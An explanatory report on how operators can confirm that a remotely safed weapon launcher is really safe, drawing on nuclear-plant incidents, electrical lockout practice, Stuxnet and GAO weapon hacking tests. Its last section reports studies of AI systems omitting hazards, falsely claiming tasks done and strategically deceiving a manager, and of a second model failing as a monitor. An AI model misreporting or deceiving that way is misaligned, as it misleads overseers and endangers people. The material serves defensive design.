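The redesigned panel shows seven conditions, while the old light showed two. Operators have to learn all seven, and the rare ones will be the hardest to remember. The Department of Defense's 1999 edition tells designers to use lights sparingly and to show only the information that people need to operate the system effectively. It forbids showing redundant information to a single operator unless the required reliability calls for it. The control room at Three Mile Island had more than 100 alarms in a few minutes, which is a good reason to limit what a panel shows.

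The designer can reduce how much operators must learn at first by giving several conditions the same response. A new operator could work safely knowing that only green allows an approach, and learn the differences between the other conditions later. Those differences matter mainly to whoever has to fix the fault.

The problem gets harder as one operator supervises more launchers. Suppose she has ten, and each independently shows a yellow UNKNOWN 2 percent of the time because of radio trouble. At least one will be yellow about 18 percent of the time. With 30 launchers, that rises to about 45 percent, and yellow becomes a normal sight on the screen. A single summary light hiding the individual panels would give her little information, because it would be yellow for nearly half the shift.

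The NRC notes that people may be less willing to look for information when they have to open another screen to see it, and less likely to come across it by chance. It says that highly reliable automation especially needs conspicuous signs of anomalies, because users may not investigate a system that rarely goes wrong. So a disagreement alarm should appear without any action by the operator, while the loop resistance and message counts can stay on a page for maintainers. The military standard is less strict. Edition G of the Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012) required system status "at all times" but let the system provide it either automatically or on request. Edition H drops "at all times" from the corresponding clause and keeps the choice. Status on request is not enough for a weapon that people are about to approach, because an operator who believes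 the launcher is safe has no reason to request it.

The best way to reduce nuisance warnings is often to fix what causes them. If a better antenna cuts the time each launcher spends in UNKNOWN from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, at least one of 30 launchers will be yellow only about 3 percent of the time. Removing the UNKNOWN state from the screen would cost less and also get rid of the yellow lights, but the radio would still be failing and the operator would no longer know.

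Staying away also takes some time. If 1 in 50 SAFE commands ends in UNKNOWN and each of those requires a half-hour inspection, a crew that sends 20 commands a day will spend an average of 12 minutes a day on inspections. Inspecting after every command would take ten hours. The UNKNOWN state lets the crew inspect only the launchers about which the console has no information.

### "Traceable" and "transparent" feedback

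US policy on autonomous weapons requires feedback about a weapon's status but does not specify its form. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, required the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to "provide traceable feedback on system status". The department's reissued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) changed "traceable" to "transparent".

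Traceable feedback might let the operator find out that a green light came from the barrier sensor at 14:32, or it might only let investigators reconstruct the events afterwards from a log. The clause doesn't explain the word in either edition. Transparent feedback suggests something that the operator can see and understand at the time. For a SAFE light, the first reading of "traceable" would demand more than transparency, because a lamp can be clear to the operator even if its sensor measures the wrong part.

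Other changes in 2023 keep part of the older idea. The Department of Defense now also asks for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. "Traceable" is still one of the department's ethical principles for AI, where it concerns how people develop and document AI capabilities. Both versions require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and the 2023 text adds the example of clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. Such an indication would tell the launcher's operator that the motor is supposed to close the barrier, but she also needs to know whether it did.

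Neither version of the feedback clause specifies whether status means the commanded or the sensed state, which part the sensor must measure, how old a reading may be, or what the operator should see when the link fails. The Department of Defense's 2012 text did prohibit semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected, but this rule did not cover what the console should show.

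Both versions also present the feedback requirement as a way to help operators make decisions about engaging targets. A maintenance crew checking whether it can walk up to a launcher isn't making that kind of decision. The directive also doesn't cover every weapon that someone might make safe remotely, since both versions exclude mines and unguided munitions.

The 2023 directive applies to everything from missiles to armed drones, so it can't reasonably specify where to put a sensor. It refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard. This lack of detail becomes dangerous if a programme office treats compliance with the directive as evidence that a status display is sound. A contractor could argue that a lamp wired to the SAFE button gives transparent feedback, because every operator understands at once what it appears to mean. To rule that lamp out, the contract would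 have to require the green light to depend on a recent reading from the barrier, and require a test in which the barrier stays open after a SAFE command.

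## What can take the place of looking at the hardware?

Even if a contract requires the green light to depend on a recent reading from the barrier, one faulty sensor can produce a false green. To catch the fault, the crew needs evidence from another source, preferably one they can check without sending a colleague to open the housing.

### A tripped valve at Salem

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, a badly adjusted switch hid a fault for eight days in 1983. A steam turbine drove one of the plant's backup pumps, which sent water to the steam generators in an emergency. If a valve on the turbine's steam supply tripped shut, someone had to latch it again before the pump could run. Trager's review for the NRC, *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train* (1984), dates the fault to 3 August. An operator taking the pump out of service apparently pressed "trip"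 instead of "stop", and nobody latched the valve after the maintenance and testing that day.

The control room had a light for a tripped valve but none for a latched one, so the operators could only infer that the pump was ready from the light being off. The light depended on a limit switch, which is triggered when a moving part reaches a certain position. This switch was out of adjustment, so the light stayed off. On 11 August the water in a steam generator ran low and the pump failed to start. The plant's operating rules allowed only three days without the pump. Trager considered the event minor because the electric backup pumps still worked.

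The company asked for a new light that would show when the valve was latched, but was still waiting for it nine months later, in May 1984. In the meantime, workers looked at the valve every day. Daily checks would have cut the eight days to one at most. The remedies also included regular adjustment and testing of the limit switches, and a check at the valve itself after each reset.

Two months after the first fault, looking at the hardware didn't reveal a mistake at the plant's other reactor. A worker resetting the same kind of valve turned its handwheel to set the linkage but didn't turn it back, which left the valve tripped. The valve had no position marker, so only someone who knew the linkage well could have seen the mistake. About an hour later, a control room operator noticed the trip light was on. The company then added a position indicator and instructions to the valve. A colleague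 who opens the launcher's housing would need a similar mark to tell a closed barrier from one that has stopped just short of closing.

Salem's valve disabled a pump rather than leaving a weapon armed. But the operators at the first reactor, like a launcher operator with a false safe indication, saw nothing on their panel that gave them a reason to go and look.

### How electricians prove that a circuit is dead

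A live wire looks the same as a dead one, and touching the wrong one can kill. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), the US workplace rule for this problem, requires several steps before anyone works on a circuit as dead:

1. Disconnect the equipment from every source of electrical energy. A push button, selector switch or interlock can't be the only thing keeping the power off.
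2. Discharge capacitors, and block any other stored energy that could make the parts live again.
3. Put a lock and a tag on each disconnecting switch.
4. Try the controls, or confirm in some other way that the equipment can't restart.
5. Test the parts that workers could touch, in case voltage is reaching them from another source.
6. If the circuit is above 600 volts, check the tester immediately before and after step 5.

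Until someone has locked or tagged the circuit, workers must treat it as live. Trying to start the machine and testing it with a meter catch different mistakes. A machine with a broken start button won't start even if its wires are live, but a meter will detect the voltage.

*Zero-voltage Verification Procedure* (2026), from the California accelerator laboratory SLAC, describes equipment that workers have switched off, locked and discharged as "de-energized but not yet in an electrically safe condition" until they have tested it with a meter. SLAC has workers check the meter on a known source before and after every test, whatever the voltage.

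The two checks are necessary because a broken meter reads zero even on a live wire. The first check, on a source known to be live, shows that the meter works before the test, and the second shows that it didn't fail during the test. Electricians call this sequence live-dead-live, and the Daily Reporter (2026), a trade publication, still includes it in the standard procedure. The article also warns against relying on non-contact testers below 1,000 volts, because they detect only alternating current and can't read through metal shielding. Such a tester could pass both checks on an ordinary live wire and still read nothing on a shielded one. The known source therefore has to resemble the circuit being tested. SLAC requires an alternating-current source for alternating-current circuits and a direct-current source for direct-current circuits.

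To use a handheld meter, someone usually has to open a cabinet that may still be live. OHS Online's *Listing Requirements Help Absence-of-Voltage Testers Become a Better Way* (2019) cites a survey in which 18.3 percent of facilities had an injury involving handheld voltage testers over five years. The article promotes an alternative, a tester permanently wired to the conductors inside the cabinet. The worker presses a button on the outside and waits for a green light.

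Under the product standard, UL 1436, the light can come on only if the tester is touching the conductors and every voltage is below 3 volts, the safe threshold for these devices. An unlit light never counts as proof that the power is off. The tester must also carry out live-dead-live by itself, measuring a known voltage correctly before and after the test. It needs its own power source because the cabinet is normally dead at the time.

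These testers can also miss live parts. EFCOG's *Guidance for Installation and use of Permanently Mounted Test Devices*, written by contractors at US Energy Department sites, recommends them but warns that each covers a single source of power. If someone later connects solar panels to the cabinet, the green light may correctly show that the original supply is off while other parts are live. EFCOG therefore wants regular maintenance to include checking for equipment changes that invalidate the test. A flat battery is less dangerous because it only prevents a valid test.

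A successful test also goes out of date. At SLAC, any change to the lockout cancels the earlier verification, and the workers must start again. EFCOG's *Test Before Touch Voltage Testing* (2024) recommends a quick test just before anyone touches a conductor, in addition to the original verification.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

An electrician's meter measures the voltage that could hurt him, whereas the launcher's sensor measures only the barrier's position.

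A circuit has no energy left to cause a shock once someone has disconnected and discharged it, but a weapon still contains its explosives and propellant after a crew cuts the firing power. A fire or a hard impact might still set them off.

The live-dead-live test, in which an electrician checks the meter on a live source before and after testing a circuit, is also harder to copy. The electrician can check the meter at any time, but nobody should arm a loaded launcher to find out whether its sensor works. If the launcher starts out armed, the operator can still do the first half of the test. If the sensor reads "open" before the SAFE command and "closed" after it, the contact was not welded shut before the command, though it could have failed since.

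EFCOG accepts a similar compromise for a voltage test station, a set of test points on the outside of a cabinet. The station can't check itself, so workers confirm that voltage reaches it before they turn the power off, then test again with a portable meter. If a wire inside the station broke between the two readings, the second could still be a false zero.

### A second sensor and the faults it shares

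Suppose the designer adds a light beam that the barrier interrupts when it closes, with its own battery and radio. The console now shows green only if both the beam and the original contact indicate a closed barrier. If each sensor misses 5 percent of unsafe cases and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss is:

5% × 5% = 0.25%

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as ice that holds both sensors in the "closed" condition. That cause defeats both sensors in 0.5 percent of unsafe cases. The other 4.5 percent of each sensor's misses are still independent, so the total is:

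0.5% + (4.5% × 4.5%) ≈ 0.7%

The second sensor is still worth having, but it leaves nearly three times as many missed cases as in the first calculation. If the hardware fails once in 1,000 commands, the chance that a launcher with a green light is unsafe is about 1 in 140,000, compared with 1 in 400,000 if the sensors were fully independent.

| Sensors that must agree | Unsafe cases missed if independent | Unsafe cases missed if a tenth of misses have a shared cause |
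|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | about 0.7% |
| 3 | about 0.01% | about 0.5% |

A third sensor barely helps in the last column because the shared cause affects it too. Halving the chance of the shared cause would help slightly more, reducing the misses of two sensors to about 0.48 percent. Money for a third sensor might therefore be better spent on a heater that keeps ice off the housing.

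Shared parts are easy to overlook. At the Ginna nuclear plant in 1983, a red light showed that a steam valve like Salem's was latched, and a green light showed that it was closed. Trager found that both lights depended on one limit switch. After a contractor apparently bumped the valve's lever, debris kept the valve from moving far enough to operate the switch. The red light stayed on, and someone discovered the fault while walking through the plant. One of the NRC's *Information Notices* from the following year is about water-level instruments that share a reference leg, a column of water they use for comparison. If it drains, they all misread the level. At F.E. Warren, five control centres shared a communications network.

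The launcher's two sensors should detect the barrier in different ways and use different power supplies, radios and software. Different technicians should adjust them, because a technician who misunderstood the instructions could misadjust both. Even with these precautions, neither sensor would detect a cracked barrier.

The independence of two sensors is difficult to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that they jointly miss fewer than 0.7 percent of unsafe cases, technicians would need about 430 tests without a joint miss. The "tenth" in the calculation is an assumption, and an employer will usually have to estimate the real share from the design.

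Requiring both sensors to agree also produces more false unsafe indications. If each sensor wrongly shows 1 percent of safe launchers as open, the display will fail to show green for about 2 percent of safe launchers. A crew that sends 20 commands a day would make about four unnecessary inspections every ten days, compared with about two with a single sensor.

### Trying the function under harmless conditions

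A functional test can find faults that no sensor covers. A technician removes the explosives and replaces the rocket's igniter with a small lamp. He arms the launcher, presses FIRE and sees the lamp light. He then orders SAFE and presses FIRE again. If the lamp lights, current is still getting through, whatever the console shows. Finally, he arms the launcher and lights the lamp once more, completing what electricians call a live-dead-live test.

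The test covers only the electrical path, so it wouldn't show whether a barrier could stop an explosion. Running the test on a loaded launcher could also fire it. A designer could have the console send a current much too weak to fire the igniter and check whether it arrives, but the crew's safety would then depend on the part that limits the current.

A pass also applies only to the time of the test. At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, a turbine-driven pump passed its test at 6:20 p.m. on 30 October 1983. It failed to start about 25 hours later, and the cause of the trip was unknown.

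Tests can even introduce the fault. At Salem's other reactor, a worker who had just finished a routine test left the valve tripped. The NRC's *Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine-Driven Auxiliary Feedwater Train* (1984) counts maintenance as a significant factor in four of five similar events, though Trager had counted three. After a technician tests the launcher, someone therefore has to confirm that everything is reconnected and the barrier is closed.

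### Making the display matter less

If current can reach the igniter only through a removable plug, a crew member can take the plug out and keep it in her pocket while the others work in front of the launcher. A false green light is then much less dangerous, because no command from the console can send current to the igniter. She also controls when the launcher can become live again, much as an electrician who locks out a circuit is normally the one who removes the lock.

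A remotely operated switch is more convenient but gives weaker protection. *Arm/Disarm (AD) Switch*, a product page from the manufacturer EBAD, describes a rotary switch that breaks the electrical path to an ordnance initiator and has its own S or A indicator. Electrical commands turn the switch, so a mistaken command could presumably turn it back. The US workplace rule doesn't allow electricians to rely on this kind of control device alone. At the launcher, the remote switch could reduce the danger while someone walks up to remove the plug. Better still, the designer could put the plug at the end of a cable, outside the area where the weapon could hurt anyone.

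Designers can also make the dangerous arrangement physically impossible. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an edition of the US fuze standard, lists as an option a feature that prevents anyone from installing an armed fuze in a munition. For example, a part might stick out when the fuze is armed, so that the fuze doesn't fit. The worker then doesn't need to notice or interpret an indicator.

Some faults go undetected even when the plug has been removed. Damaged insulation could bring current from another circuit into the wires beyond the gap, as the added solar panels could in the electrical cabinet. Somebody might also remove the plug from the wrong launcher.

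The main drawback of removing a launcher's plug is that the launcher takes longer to make ready. In a 1959 letter summarised by the National Security Archive, General Thomas Power called for "a point of balance" between safety and the reliability and speed of nuclear weapons. If a launcher has to fire within two minutes, its plug can't be with someone half an hour away. A crew can usually accept the delay during transport, training and maintenance.

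### Opening a few launchers

An employer with 200 launchers could have inspectors open 20 chosen at random. If every lamp is wired to the wrong part, the first inspection should reveal it. If ten launchers have a snapped linkage, the sample has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one launcher has the fault, the chance is 10 percent.

Sampling is therefore good at finding design or manufacturing mistakes that affect many launchers, which are also the mistakes most likely to defeat two sensors at once. It reveals very little about whether the launcher in front of a crew is safe today.

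The choice of which weapons to inspect has to be random, or at least cover each group that could differ. At Minot, the radar navigator inspected only the six missiles under one wing, and the six live warheads were under the other. A random check of six missiles would have missed every live warhead only once in 924 times, and checking one missile under each wing would certainly have found one.

### Unsafe until shown safe

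A procedure can also protect the crew while nobody knows the barrier's position. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires workers at electrical test facilities to treat ungrounded terminals as energized until tests show that they aren't. Under a similar rule, everyone would stay away from the launcher until the operator had the required evidence.

The employer has to define what evidence can replace looking at the hardware, because a rule that accepts any green light adds no protection. The employer might require agreement between two sensors that technicians have recently tested with the barrier held open. The approval should expire if conditions change or anyone sends another command, just as changing a lockout cancels the verification at SLAC.

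| Measure | Cost and delay | Danger to people | Faults it can leave undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor with its own link | Extra equipment on each launcher, but little delay | Low, if its wiring can't feed the firing circuit | Shared causes, and damage that neither sensor measures |
| Functional test | Takes the launcher out of service | Low with the explosives removed, higher on a loaded weapon | Later failures, and parts the test doesn't exercise |
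| Removable plug | A cheap part, but the weapon can't fire quickly | Someone may have to approach to remove it | Current from elsewhere, and the effects of fire or impact |
| Sample inspection | Hours of work for each sample | Inspectors handle weapons and may disturb them | Faults in launchers outside the sample |
| Treating it as unsafe | No new equipment, but possibly long delays | Low for the crew, though others may need the weapon | Any fault, because staying away doesn't test the hardware |

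When a weapon doesn't have to be ready to fire, a plug is probably the best first measure, since it protects the crew even if every indicator is wrong. For a launcher that must stay ready, a second sensor is more practical, along with fault tests and sample inspections to look for shared causes of failure. This ranking is based on engineering reasoning because the sources above don't compare the measures on weapons.

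### When there is no independent evidence

When the camera is broken, the second radio is dead and nobody can safely reach the launcher, the operator should treat it as armed, even if its SAFE light is green. A 2018 briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, lists "knowing when" an unmanned system may be unsafe among the usual safety concerns for such systems.

Pressing SAFE again may free a stuck barrier, but a second green light from the same sensor is not independent evidence. The operator should keep people out of the danger area and wait for any stored firing energy to drain. If the launcher has a separate remote power switch, she can use it, though she still won't know whether it worked. Specialists may be able to send a robot with a camera. She should report "SAFE ordered, barrier unverified", because a colleague on the next shift who hears only "safe" may send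 a crew forward.

If staying away would endanger someone else, such as a wounded soldier beside the launcher, a commander who can weigh both dangers should decide whether anyone approaches. The Department of Defense, in its guide for unmanned systems, asks programmes to document departures from its safety precepts and have the appropriate authority approve the added risk. An employer could settle in advance who makes that decision for the launcher. If an approach is approved, as few people as possible should go, and they should keep out of the line of fire. Even if they come back unharmed, the event should be logged as an approach to a launcher in an unknown state, so that nobody later counts it as a successful check of the light.

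## What changes when an intruder or an AI system can shape the report?

The calculations so far have treated a false green light as an accident. Ice may jam a barrier whether or not a crew is about to walk in front of the launcher. But an intruder in the launcher's software can choose when the light is wrong, and might leave it correct for years and falsify it only when someone is about to walk there.

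Suppose the light is wrong after one SAFE command in 20,000, and a crew approaches the launcher after one command in 100. If the errors fall at random, the light is wrong for 1 approach in 20,000. If every error comes just before an approach, the light is wrong for 1 approach in 200. The light's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so the employer couldn't use that figure to tell them apart.

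A good inspection record also becomes weaker evidence. Passing 300 inspections counted slightly in favour of the lamp wired to a battery, because it could have failed one of them. A light controlled by an intruder who is waiting to act will pass every inspection, just as a sound light will, so an inspector should stay exactly as suspicious as he was at the start, however many inspections he makes.

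Deliberate fault tests lose some of their value for a similar reason. Software can detect that a technician has removed the explosives, switched the launcher to maintenance mode and held the barrier open. If the false reports appear only in service, even 59 perfect tests will not uncover them. The tests are more useful when the software receives the same signals as in ordinary use, which is hard to arrange with the explosives removed.

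An intruder also invalidates the calculation of how much a second sensor helps, because that calculation assumes the two sensors' errors are mostly independent. If both readings pass through the same console, one intruder can change both, which is a common-cause failure. Even with two consoles, someone who has broken into one probably has the skill and motive to break into the other.

### Normal readings at Natanz

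The best-known case happened at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where fast-spinning machines called centrifuges separate the forms of uranium. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged the centrifuges by changing how they ran. Meanwhile, the operators' screens kept showing normal operation, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), a reconstruction by the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that the plant may have lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

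Outsiders have only second-hand accounts of what the operators believed. In 2012, the journalist David Sanger, citing interviews with unnamed officials, reported in the *New York Times* that the Iranians had blamed the centrifuge failures on bad parts, faulty engineering or their own incompetence. Centrifuges break in any enrichment plant, so these explanations were plausible, as were William Zewe's explanations for the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island. Sanger also reported that the Iranians eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw.

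Natanz shows that someone can deliberately make operators' screens look normal, although it was an industrial plant and its displays did not show the status of a weapon. The broken centrifuges eventually gave the Iranians a reason to doubt their screens, but an open barrier might not provide such a clue.

### What testers did to American weapons

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the military's own testers broke into weapon systems. Between 2012 and 2017, they found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw and manipulate the system. A third made users'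 screens display an instruction to insert two quarters to continue.

A team that can make a screen show the message about quarters, which nobody would believe, could presumably make it show SAFE instead. The GAO's public account doesn't describe a test in which anyone made an armed weapon appear safe.

It does describe how operators explained what happened. In one test, the testers crashed the system, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In another, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. They were in much the same position as a launcher crew that sees ten false red lights for every true one. An unreliable system is easier to attack unnoticed because its users already have an innocent explanation for anything odd.

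Some programme officials told the GAO that their systems were secure, and they dismissed some test results as unrealistic. The GAO thought the known vulnerabilities were probably only a fraction of the total, since the military had not tested every programme and the tests did not cover every kind of threat.

In a follow-up report in March 2021, the GAO found that the Department of Defense had improved its guidance and was carrying out more cybersecurity assessments. But it also examined contracts for five weapon programmes and found that three had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them. If a launcher's contract doesn't require protection for the barrier reading, the contractor doesn't have to provide any.

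### A warning left out

An AI system can also produce false reports without an intruder. Suppose the employer adds a language model, an AI system that generates text, to the launcher's console. It processes messages from ten launchers and writes lines for the operator such as "Launcher 4 is safe". The model might omit a warning, falsely report that it has completed a task, or deceive the operator. The research below involves medical text, program code, email accounts and simulated trading, and none of it shows an AI system misreporting a weapon as safe.

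To measure what AI models leave out, Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lump in the lung and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, mentioned the dangerous finding in only 8 and 9 percent of scenarios, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 48 and 53 percent.

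A third instruction told the four models to report only the lump, and none ever mentioned the danger, which one could defend as obedience. The work-up instruction is more worrying because it didn't forbid anything, and a doctor could easily give it without realising what the models would leave out. OpenAI's two models completed the requested work-up in about nine cases out of ten, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect anything was missing.

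Shin repeated the test on three larger models, using 24 of the scenarios. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger under either narrow instruction, though few of its answers to the work-up instruction were usable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, including 96 percent when the instruction forbade any other finding and counted a safety warning as a failure. A model can therefore avoid these omissions, but a buyer can't assume that a more capable one will.

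The scenarios were short and artificial, other language models judged most of the answers, and hazards in a parallel set of driving scenarios were harder to suppress, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a launcher. The pattern would still matter there, because if the operator asks for a summary of launcher 4's battery and radio, the answer might leave out a message that the barrier is open. An acceptance test that always asked about the barrier would never expose the problem, because the omission depends on what the operator asks.

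### A task reported as done

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that can take actions on a computer. The agents had email accounts, file storage and a chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using them and trying to make them fail.

In the clearest mismatch, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its own email program instead. It then reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner looked at the mail provider's website and found the email still in the mailbox. The reset had wiped only the local setup, and without that setup Ash could no longer access its email.

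This resembles a lamp that lights when the operator presses SAFE. The agent took an action and reported its intended result. The owner discovered the error by checking a source that the reset hadn't affected.

The paper's other examples are less clear-cut. Ash deleted researchers' names from its stored files and said the record was gone. This was partly true, but the names remained in the conversation it was still processing. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, a promise it had no means of keeping, and replied again whenever someone new addressed it. When a researcher asked a different agent for all emails from a 12-hour period, it listed six. After he asked it to cross-check, it listed 18 conversations.

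Shapira and colleagues used a method designed to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate how often agents fail. Their setup was also unreliable, and scheduled tasks often didn't run. The study shows that such mismatches happen, but it doesn't provide a rate that an employer could use to calculate risk. The incomplete list may be the most relevant example for someone supervising many launchers, since an operator who asks which launchers are unsafe could receive a list that is accurate but leaves one out.

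### Deception

An omission or a false claim of completion need not be deceptive. Shin calls the omissions non-strategic because they served no apparent goal. The account of the email does not show that the agent had information that the message was still in the mailbox. To call a report deceptive, researchers need evidence that the system had contrary information and that the false report served some goal.

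In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trader for a simulated firm that needed to make money. The model received an insider tip, and the firm's management disapproved of trading on such tips. In many runs it made the trade and gave its manager a different reason, even though its earlier working notes mentioned the tip. The researchers created the pressure on purpose, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the result shows only that this behaviour is possible.

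The distinction matters because different checks would expose each failure.

| Failure | Example at the launcher | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A battery summary leaves out the open barrier | Asking the same system for every hazard |
| False claim of completion | "Launcher 4 safed" after a command that never arrived | Reading the barrier's position |
| Deception | The system has an "open" reading and reports "closed" so that a mission can finish on time | Comparing the report with readings that the system can't alter |

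Asking an AI system more questions may correct an omission, but it is a poor test for deception because the same system gives the answers. Like an intruder who waits, a system that deceives only under certain pressures could pass every test that lacks those pressures.

### Can a second AI system check the first?

Shin tried using a second model to check the first. GPT-4o mini wrote 24 work-ups and omitted the dangerous finding from all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each work-up with the original description and caught every omission. On 24 scenarios without a dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts, none of them for a made-up acute finding. This worked well because the second model had the original description and an open instruction. If it had received only the first model's summary, it would have had nothing to check that summary against.

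Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models respond to assurances from another program. They used 916 pairs of functions (short pieces of code) from real software, each pair made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits in total, usually with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, but others falsely stated that a missing safeguard was present or that a safeguard added by the repair was missing.

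These two kinds of false note correspond to false safe and false unsafe indications. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to search the code for the safeguard and find it. Like the people in the *Niels Juel* case and at Three Mile Island, the models tended to check after an alarm but usually not after an assurance.

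Telling the models to treat assurances with caution didn't reliably help. The best such instruction improved results by 18 points on the first set of code, but the gain didn't hold on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step worked better. On 300 new pairs, it raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

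The models could check a note because they could read the code. A model at the launcher's console that received only the message "barrier closed" would have nothing to check it against. Adding another model that received the same message would give the operator a second opinion based on the same evidence.

Shapira and colleagues describe agents making this mistake. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. The agents asked that same account whether its user was the owner, and accepted the answer that he was. They then cited each other's agreement as support. Their conclusion was right, but an impostor could have given the same answer.

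### How people respond to a wrong answer from an AI system

An operator could still catch the error herself. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton business school, tested how well people do this. In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and 238 of the people could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others with equal confidence.

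Participants opened the chatbot on about half the questions. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people working alone also choose the same tempting wrong answer. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of questions right. People who had access to it got 71.0 percent right when its answers were correct and 31.5 percent right when they were wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 percent against 65 percent), although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

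In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20 percent in the group without money or feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which helped. The launcher's operator could have an incentive, but she would rarely learn which green lights were false.

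In Shaw and Nave's study, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. In the 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people with a more trusting attitude to automation caught more failures. The tasks differed, as the 1993 participants watched a machine for faults, while Shaw and Nave's had to reject a confident answer. Employers therefore have no good basis yet for choosing operators by how trusting they are.

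The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later study with an AI model that answered most of the questions wrong. Participants' accuracy was 27 percent without the AI and 9 percent with it. Their willingness to admit they didn't know fell from 44 percent to 3 percent, and paying them raised it only to 8 percent. If this effect carries over to the launcher, an operator who would otherwise have reported "barrier unverified" might report "safe" because an AI system had offered her an answer.

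These studies, like the classic automation-bias experiments, used tasks in which mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. They are good evidence that a fluent wrong answer can override a person's own judgement, but they can't reliably show how often this would happen to a weapon crew.

### A Chinese ship and a standard report

A recent military case had high stakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a document that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the document, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

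The details come from CNN's sources, summarised in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. An analyst had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the document, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and called the operation off.

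The analyst had also used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The format probably hid how the analyst had reached the conclusion, the information they most needed. Similarly, a green SAFE symbol on a console would look the same whether it came from a switch on the barrier or from a language model's reading of old messages.

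The account depends on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. One source said the report "almost started a war", but this was that person's judgement. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from the chatbot and how much from the information it received.

This was also a false report of danger, and officials had good reason to examine the evidence before boarding a Chinese ship. They probably would not have checked a false report that the ship was harmless.

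### Readings that the reporting system can't change

Most of these failures can be remedied in the same way, by taking the safe indication from an instrument that the reporting system cannot alter. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a conceptual paper on the security of AI agents, includes "decoupled evidence" among its five design principles. Dykstra, who works for a subsidiary of the defence contractor RTX, warns that plausible explanations can take the place of evidence. The paper argues for its principles but does not test them.

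At the launcher, the designer could fit a separate switch to the barrier and connect it by its own wires to a lamp on the outside of the housing. A simple camera with its own link could show the lamp to the operator. The AI system could receive a copy of the switch's signal through a one-way connection. If the system's summary omitted the open barrier or listed a failed command as successful, the lamp would still be dark.

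Suppose an intruder or an AI system makes the main display show green for every unsafe launcher. If the crew requires both the display and the separate lamp to be green, and the lamp misses 5 percent of unsafe cases, they will accept 5 percent of unsafe launchers as safe instead of all of them. But an intruder who knows that ice freezes the lamp's switch in its "closed" position can wait for ice, so the employer has to fix the lamp's predictable faults even if they are rare.

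Digital signatures give limited protection over a long radio link. The controller at the launcher attaches to each reading a code that only it can produce, and the console checks the code to detect any change made on the way. The check can't catch false readings from the controller itself, because the controller signs those too.

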